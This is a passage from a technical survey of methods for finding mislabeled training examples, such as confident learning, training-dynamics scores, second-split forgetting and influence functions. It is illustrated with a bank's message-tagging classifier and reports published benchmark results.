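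Confident learning can also do very well on mistakes that people really made. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on random flips and on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by individual crowd workers. The AUC was between 0.967 and 0.998, and in the main comparison at least 92% of the flagged examples were real errors. In CIFAR-10's test set, which has the original labels, only 20% of the flagged examples were errors. The photographs are of the same kind, but the crowd workers' labels contain many more mistakes. When a dataset has few errors, most of the examples left to flag are odd but correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), an earlier study of CIFAR-10, also found that the examples the method flagged didn't match the errors people recognized.

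Even when many models all get an image wrong, its label can be correct. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 ordinary supervised classifiers in the study got wrong. Of these, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. The other 39%, more than 700 images, were hard but correctly labeled.

### Calibrating the probabilities first

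A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about large classes and underconfident about small ones. A filter that relies on their probabilities will flag too many examples from the small classes.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, corrected the model's confidence before using it to score the training examples. They set aside some examples with clean labels, compared the model's confidence on them with those labels, and learned a curve that converts raw confidence into more accurate probabilities.

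A test on text messages, about 90% of them legitimate and the rest spam, showed the problem. Without calibration, the top five suspects from a score based on the model's confidence during training were all labeled "spam", and three of them really were spam. With calibration, four of the top five were labeled "legitimate", and two of those were actually spam. Calibration raised the number of real errors in the top five only from two to three, but the filter no longer concentrated on the smaller class.

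The main test used 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by simple rules, such as marking a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The rules' errors depend on the content of each example, so they are more realistic than random flips, but they aren't human labelers' mistakes. For each dataset, Chibane and colleagues removed the most suspicious examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on a clean test set. With cleanlab's score, calibration using one correction method lowered the test loss on 12 datasets and raised it on 4. Using the other method, it lowered the loss on 14 and raised it on 3.

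Some gains were large. On Amazon reviews, the test loss was 0.63 without filtering, 0.59 after filtering with the ordinary score and 0.35 with the calibrated one, close to the 0.33 that came from removing all the mislabeled examples and no others. On the text-message dataset, calibrating this score made no difference to the loss.

The cleanlab score in this comparison was only the average held-out probability of the recorded label. It left out the count table and the thresholds for each class, which already correct for some differences in confidence, so the full procedure might gain less from calibration. Calibration also needs clean labels. A few dozen clean examples helped, and the benefit leveled off in the hundreds, but calibration examples with the same kinds of errors as the training data gave no clear improvement. The bank would therefore need a small trusted set that includes examples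 from its smaller tags.

Chibane and colleagues used small classes as a stand-in for hard examples, and the calibrated filter stopped removing examples from those classes at a higher rate than the rest. But a small class may have dozens of similar members. The deposit-box and savings requests have the same raw probabilities, so calibration gives them the same corrected probabilities and moves them up or down the ranking together.

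### Looking for errors in the embeddings

The creators of *Adaptive Label Error Detection* wanted to find more of the errors that confident learning misses. Their method, ALED, uses a network's embeddings instead of its final predictions, because the last layer is especially prone to memorizing wrong labels. It handles two classes at a time, in these steps:

1. Take each image's embedding from just before the network's final layer.
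2. Reduce it to a few numbers, which removes much of the noise. One number measures the image's position along the line between the centers of the two classes, and the others come from random directions.
3. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using an estimate that outliers can't easily distort.
4. Divide the image's likelihood under the other label by its likelihood under the recorded label, averaging over ten sets of random directions, and flag the image if the ratio is above 2.

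The tests used four sets of medical images, with 5% of the labels flipped at random. With a pretrained network on chest X-rays for pneumonia, ALED had 85% recall and 84% precision, compared with 42% and 94% for confident learning. On images of blood cells, ALED had 91% recall and 96% precision, compared with 29% and 100%. In a breast-image dataset with 546 training examples, ALED found only 7% of the errors, and confident learning found none. Without pretraining, ALED's precision on the chest X-rays dropped to between 51% and 57%.

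In a separate experiment with 10% of the chest X-ray labels flipped, deleting the examples ALED flagged and retraining reduced test error by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning. Deleting flagged examples doesn't always help. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) tried this with three other detectors in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* and got no improvement.

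Much of ALED's advantage seems to come from its cutoff for flagging images. Confident learning often ranked the images about as well but flagged far fewer of them, so a bank that reviews a fixed number of top suspects might gain little by switching to ALED. It's unclear whether confident learning had held-out probabilities in this comparison. If it didn't, memorized labels would have lowered its recall.

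All of ALED's tests used random label flips, which are easier to find than plausible human mistakes, and none measured what happened to rare examples. The likelihood ratio could misjudge those examples. Suppose the bank adapts the method to its messages and reduces each embedding to one number. Messages tagged "close account" center on 0 and those tagged "transfer" center on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A transfer request wrongly tagged "close account" sits at 4 and has a ratio of about 3,000. The deposit-box message resembles neither group. If it lands at 10, its ratio is about 80 trillion, so it looks far more suspicious than the real error. If it lands at −6, it is just as far from the nearest group, but ALED would treat its tag as almost certainly correct.

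## Using the course of training to separate hard examples from mislabeled ones

The bank's savings request and deposit-box message got the same held-out prediction, so that single measurement can't separate them. The bank can get many more measurements during training. A network usually goes through its training set dozens of times, and each pass is called an epoch. If the bank records the model's prediction for every message after every epoch, it can check how soon the model learned each tag, how steadily it learned it, and how easily it forgot it with further training. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorize wrong labels late. They also tend to learn rare and complex examples late, so the order of learning doesn't by itself separate these examples from errors.

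### Average confidence and its spread

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) describes a method that needs only one ordinary training run. For each example, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the probability the model gives the recorded label after each epoch. Suppose a foreign-refund question gets 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 over five epochs, for a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The mistagged savings request might get 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, for a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.05.

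Plotting the mean against the spread gives a map of the dataset. Most examples have a high mean and a low spread, and the paper calls these "easy to learn". It calls those with a low mean and a low spread "hard to learn", and those with a high spread "ambiguous". Here "ambiguous" means only that the model kept changing its prediction. On examples labeled by five annotators, disagreement between the annotators was linked to a low mean, and the spread added little information once the mean was known. So the bank should expect the hard-to-learn group to include messages that people would disagree about as well as mislabeled ones.

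To test whether the map finds errors, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. After retraining, a simple classifier that used only the mean separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. But they had flipped only easy examples, where wrong labels are about the easiest errors to find.

The same classifier then flagged about 15,000 of the 500,000 original examples in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. In that sample, they judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. For WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

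Hard-to-learn examples were also useful for training. A model trained only on the third of WinoGrande with the lowest means got 77.9% of the validation questions right, while one trained on a random third got 73.3%. On SNLI, which has more errors, training on the hardest third still gave slightly better accuracy than training on a random third (91.8% against 91.3%). It therefore makes sense to read messages with low means rather than delete them on that basis.

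### A made-up class as the cutoff

The bank still has to decide how low a score must be before it flags a message. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, proposed a way to set the cutoff without any trusted labels. Their score uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The margin at epoch t is

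M(t) = logit of the recorded label − highest logit among the other labels,

and the area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of M(t) over the epochs. Each time the network trains on the savings request, the "close account" logit goes up a little. Each time it trains on an ordinary transfer request, the "transfer" logit for the savings request goes up too, because the messages are alike. There are hundreds of transfer requests, so the margin stays negative for most of training. Averaging matters because margins jump around. In one comparison, the margins of a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one crossed several times, while their running averages stayed apart.

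The right cutoff varies between datasets. After Pleiss and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, most images with a negative AUM were mislabeled. In CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images also had a negative AUM. So they made some errors of their own to compare with:

1. Choose N/(c+1) examples at random, where N is the size of the dataset and c the number of classes, and move them to a new class that doesn't exist. With 10,003 messages and 77 tags, that is 128 messages.
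2. Train the network until the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. This is about halfway through normal training, before the network has memorized everything.
3. Find the AUM that 99% of the messages in the fake class fall below.
4. Flag every other message at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different fake class, to score the messages used in the first one.

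The members of the fake class have nothing in common, so the network can fit them only by memorizing them, as it does with random errors. The two half-length runs together take about as much compute as one normal training run.

On WebVision, whose web images are labeled by search query, the method flagged 17.8% of the images, and removing them lowered the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet it flagged 2.7%, and the error barely changed. On CIFAR-100 it removed 13% of the images, and the error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in only about 6% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so the removed images probably included many with correct labels. Pleiss and colleagues take the lower error as a sign that the method removes few useful examples, but the average error can fall even when the model gets worse at a rare kind of image.

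The cutoff can miss systematic mistakes when they are common. Pleiss and colleagues gave some of the images in each CIFAR-10 class the label of one particular other class. With 20% mislabeled, cleaning brought the test error down to 10.3%, close to the 9.2% from training on correct labels alone. With 40% mislabeled, the error was 41.3% after cleaning, compared with 43.7% without cleaning and 10.8% with correct labels alone. Similarly, if clerks put 40% of all card-arrival questions under "card delivery estimate", the model learns to give that tag a probability of about 0.4 for such questions. For a message in the fake class, it gives the fake tag a probability of only about 1 in 78. The real mistakes therefore score much higher than the fake ones, and most of them pass the cutoff.

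### Comparing messages with examples of known type

A cutoff separates examples into only two groups. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) tried to sort them into several types at once. They collected probe examples whose type they knew, 250 of each type, and trained a network on these along with the rest of the data. They recorded every example's loss after each epoch to get its loss curve. To classify an ordinary example, their method, MAP-D, finds the 20 probe examples with the most similar curves. If 15 of them are mislabeled, it gives the example a 75% probability of being mislabeled.

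Siddiqui and colleagues made most of their probes automatically. They replaced labels at random, added noise to images, or used pure noise as the image. For typical and atypical images, they chose those with the highest and lowest values of an existing score, which estimates how often networks classify an image correctly when it isn't in their training data. On new ImageNet probes, MAP-D identified the correct type about 82% of the time for the four types easiest to separate. Accuracy was about 78% with all the types included, because images with random labels had loss curves much like those of images from outside the dataset.

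The results depend heavily on the probes. A network that hasn't trained on a mislabeled image usually predicts a different label from the one given, so the atypical probes probably included some mislabeled images. Random labels are also a poor model of human labeling mistakes. Among the ImageNet images that MAP-D matched to the random-label probes, the researchers found real errors but also images with several objects, where more than one label could be right.

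The bank could make better probes from a trusted set. It would need verified messages of rare kinds, verified questions about foreign refunds, and routine messages that staff had deliberately given a plausible wrong tag. Checking a few hundred of each would be a lot of work, and the bank has few rare messages.

### Second-split forgetting

All the scores so far describe how a model learns a label. Maini and colleagues also measured how it loses one. They split the training set at random into two halves, A and B, and trained a network on A until it got every label right, including the wrong ones. Then they continued training the same network on B alone and checked after each epoch which labels from A it still predicted. This gives two numbers for every example in A:

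- First-split learning time is the earliest epoch of training on A after which the network always predicts the recorded label.
- Second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch of training on B after which the network never predicts the recorded label again.

Some examples are never forgotten. To get forgetting times for the examples in B, the bank would swap the halves and start again.

Suppose the savings request is in A, with its wrong tag. B has hundreds of ordinary transfer requests, nearly all with the right tag. Training on them changes weights that the network also uses for the savings request, and its prediction for that request soon changes to "transfer". The network forgets a correct tag more slowly when the message resembles nothing else in the archive, because B has no similar messages with a different tag to push the prediction in a particular direction. It doesn't forget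 the tag on a question about a foreign refund, because similar messages in B have the same tag and keep reinforcing it.

Maini and colleagues worked this out for a linear model with two classes, which they labeled +1 and −1. For an example x with recorded label y, the model predicts the recorded label when y(w·x) is positive, where w stands for the weights. After some training on B,

y(w·x) = y(w_A·x) + Σ βⱼ (y yⱼ)(xⱼ·x).

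The first term is what remains from training on A. The sum runs over the examples in B, and βⱼ, which is never negative, is the total weight that example j has gained in the model's updates. The product xⱼ·x is large when two examples are alike. For a mislabeled example, the similar examples in B have the opposite label, so y yⱼ is −1 and the sum falls steadily. For a rare example, the products are small and as often positive as negative, so the sum has no steady trend. Maini and colleagues prove that, with high probability, there is a point in training at which the model no longer predicts the mislabeled example's wrong label but still predicts the rare example's label.

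They found the same order in experiments. In the mixture of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, learning time failed to separate many correctly labeled photographs from mislabeled images, but forgetting time separated them clearly. They also trained BERT, a language model, on one half of a set of film-review sentences and then on the other half. Their list of sentences that it forgot within three epochs includes "Lacks depth", labeled positive, and nine others with wrong labels.

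### How well forgetting time finds errors

The next test used five image collections in which Maini and colleagues had changed 10% of the labels at random. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and MNIST and EMNIST contain handwritten characters. Cumulative accuracy counts the epochs in which the network predicted the recorded label during training on A, and cumulative confidence sums the label's probability over the same epochs. The values are AUCs.

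| Dataset | Learning time | Cumulative accuracy | Cumulative confidence | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

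Forgetting time does much better than learning time on the photographs. Maini and colleagues also write that it outperforms the alternatives on every dataset, but in their own results a simpler score from the first stage does slightly better on every dataset except Imagenette. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, where cumulative accuracy has an AUC of 0.899 and forgetting time 0.865. If the bank only wants a ranked list of likely errors, it can skip the second stage, or run it and combine learning time and forgetting time.

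The better evidence for forgetting time comes from an experiment in which Maini and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 and retrained. With the original labels, removing the images the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones, while removing the images it forgot first did less harm than random removal. With 10% wrong labels, removing the images forgotten first improved accuracy. So even when forgetting time picked out correctly labeled images, the network mostly didn't need them, whereas it needed many of the images it learned last.

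The two times also give a rough way to sort examples. Among the handwritten digits, those the network learned late and forgot early were mislabeled. Those it learned late and kept looked atypical, and those it learned early but soon forgot looked ambiguous. The bank should send examples of the first kind to someone who can correct tags, and keep examples of the second kind in the dataset unless other evidence counts against them.

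The second half can come from a different source than the first. In another experiment, A contained images from an image generator, labeled by another model, and B contained real CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the generated images that the network forgot earliest raised accuracy on real photographs by up to 10% for an older generator, and by under 2% for a newer one whose images were closer to the real ones. A bank with a large trusted set could use it as B, so that wrong tags in B don't reinforce the same mistakes in A.

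### Errors that forgetting time misses

Maini and colleagues' theory assumes that the mislabeled example belongs to a common group, and their main simulation also put errors only in common groups. In an appendix, they put the errors in rare groups instead. The network then forgot the mislabeled examples about as late as the correctly labeled rare ones, and on the whole its predictions hadn't changed by the end of training. The second training set has almost nothing that contradicts such a label, so the method misses a wrong tag on a message unlike any other.

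Their experiment on rare images didn't test single examples either. They combined the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, and within each they kept about 500 images of one kind, 250 of the next, and so on down to about 31. Averaged over 20 runs, learning time depended strongly on group size, while forgetting time hardly did. That is encouraging for small groups, but an image from the smallest group still had about 15 others of its kind in the second half, while the bank has only three credit-score messages.

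A model can also quickly forget a correctly labeled rare example if the example resembles the wrong group. The theory rules this out by assuming that different groups share no features. The deposit-box message breaks that assumption. The held-out model classified it as a transfer request, so it must share features with such requests, and training on them would probably overwrite its tag as fast as the savings request's tag. Maini and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a network to tell horses from airplanes. The network quickly forgot correctly labeled airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, because it had been relying on the background.

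Training on B for longer doesn't help. Maini and colleagues prove that if this training continues forever, their linear model ends up where it would have been without A, so its predictions for the examples in A are held-out predictions. The model no longer predicts the wrong labels, still classifies complex examples correctly, and predicts a rare example's label about half the time, by chance. All the information beyond these held-out predictions comes from how fast the network forgets, which makes the result sensitive to the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, the network learns B without forgetting anything from A, and if it is too high, the network can forget almost everything at once. For CIFAR-100, the researchers had to lower the rate to a tenth of the earlier value. The bank should try a few rates on messages it has deliberately mistagged.

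Forgetting times are fairly repeatable at a reasonable learning rate. Their correlation between runs with different random starts was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times. The correlation between forgetting times from two network designs was 0.63, but both designs forgot largely the same examples first.

### Methods that try to keep the hard examples

Many methods for training on noisy labels keep only the examples with a low loss early in training, which throws out hard examples along with mislabeled ones. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) instead trains for much longer and removes only the examples the network learns last. An example counts as learned once the network has predicted its recorded label for a fixed number of epochs in a row. When the network has learned nearly all the examples, the method drops the few percent it hasn't learned, trains a new network on the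 others, and repeats.

In a test on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images, 40% of them mislabeled with errors that depended on the image, 92% of the last 5,000 images the network learned were mislabeled, compared with 43% of the 5,000 with the highest loss. A random choice would have given about 40%. Late Stopping could also reduce the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20%. In doing so, it discarded 0.3% of the correctly labeled images in CIFAR-10 with random errors and 8% in CIFAR-100 with image-dependent errors.

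It's unknown how many of those 8% were rare, because Yuan, Feng and Liu counted all correctly labeled images rather than just the hard ones. They say there's no clear definition of a hard example with a correct label. They acknowledge that the method can't fully separate rare patterns from errors and that it removed some images from rare subclasses. Training took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.3 hours for a standard method.

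In 2023, Late Stopping beat Me-Momentum, an older method with the same aim, in seven of eight tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yuan, Feng and colleagues reran both methods with consistent settings for *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (2025), and Me-Momentum won all eight.

The 2025 study also found that the examples a network learns early can include harmful label errors. Yuan and colleagues took CIFAR-10 with 20,000 wrong labels and sorted the mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000, from the first learned to the last. They then trained a new network on each group combined with the same 30,000 correctly labeled images. The errors learned earliest did the most damage. One example is an airplane above a large stretch of sea, labeled "ship". In the network's embeddings, more than half of these early errors were closer to the center of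 the wrong class than to the center of their true class, compared with only 5% of the other errors. A clerk's plausible mistakes could well be of this kind, and a filter that flags late-learned examples would miss them.

Their method, Early Cutting, goes back to the early-learned examples with a later version of the network. It removes an example if its loss is now high, the network is confident in a different label, and small changes to the image barely affect the loss. In four tests on CIFAR-10, this check removed only 98 to 300 images. When the label errors depended on the image, 91% of the removed images were mislabeled, but when the wrong label was always the same neighboring class, fewer than half were. Test accuracy still rose in all four tests, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Yuan and colleagues argue that losing some correct early-learned examples does little harm because many others resemble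 them.

The full procedure, which selects examples in several rounds, outperformed every competing selection method in the researchers' main tables. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with labels from real annotators, where it reached 66.5% accuracy and the next best method reached 58.6%. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, it reached 73.8%, against 72.3%. These are average accuracies, and the researchers warn that the method may remove correct examples from rare classes when class sizes are very uneven. They tested it only on images.

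### Entropy with label alignment

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log(pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of label k. It's zero when the model is certain, and with two labels it is highest, at about 0.69, when each has a probability of one half. The formula doesn't use the recorded label, which is why the mislabeled mole and the hard but correctly labeled one had such similar curves in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues.

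Their score, the signed entropy integral, combines the entropy with the recorded label. After each epoch, the entropy counts as positive if the model's top prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't, and the score is the sum over all epochs. An easy image has a positive score. A hard image with a correct label tends to start out negative and turn positive as the network learns it. For a mislabeled image, the prediction usually differs from the label throughout training, so the score is strongly negative. Li and colleagues set the cutoff using a fake class, as in the AUM method, but take the average score of its members instead of the 99th percentile.

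They tested the score on images of skin, eyes and prostate tissue with 10% to 50% wrong labels. Some of the errors were random, and others followed the confusions of a trained classifier, which is closer to how people make mistakes. They also tested it on chest X-rays with labels taken from written reports, and checked the labels against the majority view of five radiologists. They report that the score finds mislabeled images better than earlier methods do. Their curves for easy, hard and mislabeled images are averages over 200 images each, so the bank can't use them to estimate how often a single hard image would be mistaken for a mislabeled one.

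The formula treats a near tie as much more suspicious than a flat contradiction of the recorded tag. Suppose a model gives the recorded tag a probability of 0.01 and another tag 0.99. The entropy is 0.06, so that epoch adds −0.06 to the score. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, it adds −0.69. This does little harm as long as the model stays unsure about mislabeled images, as it did in the medical data. At the bank, however, the score could mislead when a message fits two tags, because the model might give the recorded tag slightly less probability than the other throughout training. The bank should compare the score with AUM, which treats a flat contradiction as worse than a near tie.

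A rare example causes the same problem here. If the network predicts the wrong tag for the deposit-box message until it finally memorizes the right one, the sign will be negative for nearly all of training.

### Training that goes through the data only once

All of these methods compare several measurements of the same example. They suit the bank's tag classifier, which is small enough to go through 10,000 messages as often as necessary. Maini and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs in each stage, and Early Cutting's final CIFAR networks trained for 300. By contrast, large language models usually go through most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

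When a model sees each example only once, there is no learning time to record, and Late Stopping can't work because it also needs repetition. Second-split forgetting needs a model that has fully memorized the first half of the data, but a model often memorizes very little of a text after training on it once. The only signal left is the loss on each text just before the model trains on it. If the text has no duplicates in the training data, that loss measures a held-out prediction and has the same weaknesses as any other held-out loss.

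Mean confidence and loss curves are easier to adapt. *Dataset Cartography* notes that its two numbers could come from measurements every few training steps instead of every epoch, and Siddiqui and colleagues say the same of their curves. A developer could save the model at several points during the single pass and compute the loss of a sample of texts with each saved version. This takes extra computing. It also measures something different, because a falling loss on a text the model hasn't reached yet shows that training on other texts helps the model predict it. That help can be missing for both rare texts and false ones.

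Fine-tuning on demonstrations often runs for only a few epochs, so each example's mean and spread would be calculated from three or four values. The scores also assume one label per example. One false sentence may barely change a score averaged over an answer of hundreds of words.

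## Measuring what an example does to the model

Loss, held-out predictions and learning times don't show how an example changes the model's other predictions. This effect matters more to the bank, because a wrong tag on one savings request does little harm unless it makes the model worse at other messages. Feldman and Zhang measured such effects by training thousands of models. Gradients from a single training run give a rougher estimate with much less computation.

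### From one training step to a score

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of an example's loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. To learn from a training example z, the model takes a small step against the gradient:

new weights = old weights − η g(z),

where g(z) is the gradient and η ("eta") is the step size. The same step also changes the loss on every other message. For a message z′, the loss falls by about

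η g(z) · g(z′),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z helps with z′. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a score called TracIn on this idea. In principle it adds up the effects of every step that used z. In practice it uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

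TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(z′),

where i runs over the checkpoints. For single steps the approximation is good. On handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. Using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The derivation also starts from plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic, because training that way would be far too slow.

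### Correcting for curvature

TracIn adds up what happened during training. An influence function estimates what would happen if the bank deleted z and trained the model again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from classical statistics:

I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Deleting z from a dataset of n examples raises the loss on z′ by about I/n, so a positive I means z helps. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign, and other papers vary, so it's worth checking the convention before deleting anything.

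H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ shrinks the estimated effect when many examples depend on a weight, because moving it raises their losses, and enlarges the effect when few do.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, so Koh and Liang add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature. In a network with 2,616 weights, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of removing examples and retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used influence scores to predict the results of training on random halves of four image datasets, and got rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.50.

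### Self-influence

An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss. With TracIn at one checkpoint, ignoring the step size, it is g(z) · g(z), the squared length of the gradient g(z) of the loss on example z.

Suppose a toy classifier has only two weights. Raising the first makes it more likely to tag messages about moving money as "transfer", and raising the second makes it more likely to recognize credit-score questions. Partway through training, three messages might have these gradients:

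- A routine transfer request has the gradient (−0.2, 0), so its self-influence is 0.04.
- The savings request wrongly tagged "close account" has the gradient (3, 0), so its self-influence is 9.
- A correctly tagged credit-score question has the gradient (0, −3), so its self-influence is also 9.

The savings request has a long gradient because hundreds of transfer requests have pushed the first weight the other way. The credit-score question also has a long gradient, because hardly any message has pushed the second weight at all. Self-influence measures only the gradient's length, so it doesn't distinguish the two messages.

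Correcting for curvature makes this worse. If the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the savings request's self-influence becomes 9/2 = 4.5 and the credit-score question's becomes 9/0.1 = 90. The valid question then looks 20 times as suspicious as the mislabeled request.

Self-influence can still be useful for ranking training examples for review. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the wrong label that a trained model found most plausible. The top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of these errors, while the top fifth of an influence-function ranking contained less than half. But only a little over 4,000 of the 10,000 images in TracIn's top fifth were mislabeled. When Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, checking emails in order of self-influence found the errors faster than checking them in order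 of loss. Zhu and Cangelosi judged 16 of the 20 digits with the highest self-influence in the original MNIST data to be mislabeled or ambiguous. The choice of formula may matter little, since several methods in *Integrated Influence* (2025) had similar AUCs on small image sets with random label errors.

Self-influence needs no class labels, so it also works on ordinary text. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, found that it was high on average for text with scrambled word order and for text from an unfamiliar domain. Removing the web texts with the highest scores improved a multilingual language model on all five of their tests, so the filter removed more junk than useful material from that data. They also argue that early in training a high score often marks something new to learn, while later it more often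 marks noise. Their second method therefore gives high-scoring text extra weight at first and less weight later.

### How stable and useful self-influence is on noisy text

A ranking is of little use if it changes whenever the bank retrains the model. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, trained the same model twice with different starting weights, batch sizes and data order, and compared the two self-influence rankings. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, the top tenths of the rankings shared 78% to 88% of their examples, depending on the method and the layers it used. On ParaCrawl, a very noisy collection of German and English sentence pairs from the web, the overlap was 41% to 65%. Switching to a larger model reduced the overlap on Natural Questions to between 42% and 68%, so the bank shouldn't assume that flags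 from a small model apply to a big one.

But a stable ranking can still miss the errors. Experts had reviewed 205 of the Natural Questions examples, and none of the mislabeled ones ranked in the top 20% by self-influence. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the labels, 94% of these artificial errors ranked in the top 30%. The expert sample is small, but it suggests that planting random errors is a poor way for the bank to estimate how many real ones it would find.

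They also removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained. The translation scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The question-answering scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the score for toxic comments is accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Share removed | Score with all data | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
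| ParaCrawl | news translation | 90% | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 20.6 | 23.5 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | Wikipedia comments | 5% | 92.6 | 93.2 |

Filtering helped most when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that test data from the same source contains the same systematic errors, so a model that learns those errors scores better. This can't fully explain the results on TriviaQA, a clean but difficult question set, where filtering probably removed mostly complex examples. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers kept the best result from three choices of layers.

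Another option is to keep every example. Bejan and colleagues sorted the examples into 10 or 25 groups by self-influence and used an algorithm to adjust how often training drew from each group, based on how much the model was improving. This raised the ParaCrawl score to 31.4 and the Natural Questions score to 64.3, both better than filtering.

### Influence on a trusted set

The direction of a gradient becomes useful once there is something to compare it with. The bank can have staff check the tags on a few hundred messages and use these as a trusted set V. The influence of a training example on this set is

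I(z, V) = average of g(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) over the messages v in V,

or the same average of TracIn scores.

Suppose the toy classifier has a third weight that matters only for questions about damaged banknotes. The trusted transfer requests have an average gradient of (−0.5, 0, 0), and the trusted credit-score questions have an average of (0, −1, 0). Ignoring curvature and step size, three flagged messages would get these scores:

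| Flagged message | Gradient | Self-influence | Influence on trusted transfer requests | Influence on trusted credit-score questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-score question, correctly tagged | (0, −3, 0) | 9 | 0 | +3 |
| Savings request, wrongly tagged "close account" | (3, 0, 0) | 9 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Banknote question, tag not yet checked | (0, 0, −3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the credit-score question helps the model classify similar trusted messages, while training on the savings request makes it worse at classifying them. The trusted set has no messages similar to the banknote question, so that question's scores would be zero whether its tag was right or wrong.

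The bank should compute these scores separately for each kind of trusted message. If a trusted set of 200 messages has only two credit-score questions, and a training question about credit scores has an influence of 3 on each of them and 0 on the rest, its average influence on the whole set is 3 × 2/200 = 0.03, which is easy to mistake for zero.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested the idea on a systematic error. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, they relabeled 20% of the nines as fours, then averaged each training image's influence on the test images that the model got wrong. One cutoff flagged almost 90% of the mislabeled images and only 0.4% of the correctly labeled ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabeled. This was a favorable case, because the test set had plenty of nines to compare with.

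A correctly labeled example can also have a negative influence. Koh and Liang trained a model on hospital records to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. When they deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, the model misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these, the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient, and the three readmitted ones had a strongly negative influence. Those three records were accurate, so the right fix was to restore the 20 deleted ones. The bank's deposit-box message shares features with transfer requests, so training on its correct "close account" tag may also make the model slightly worse at those requests.

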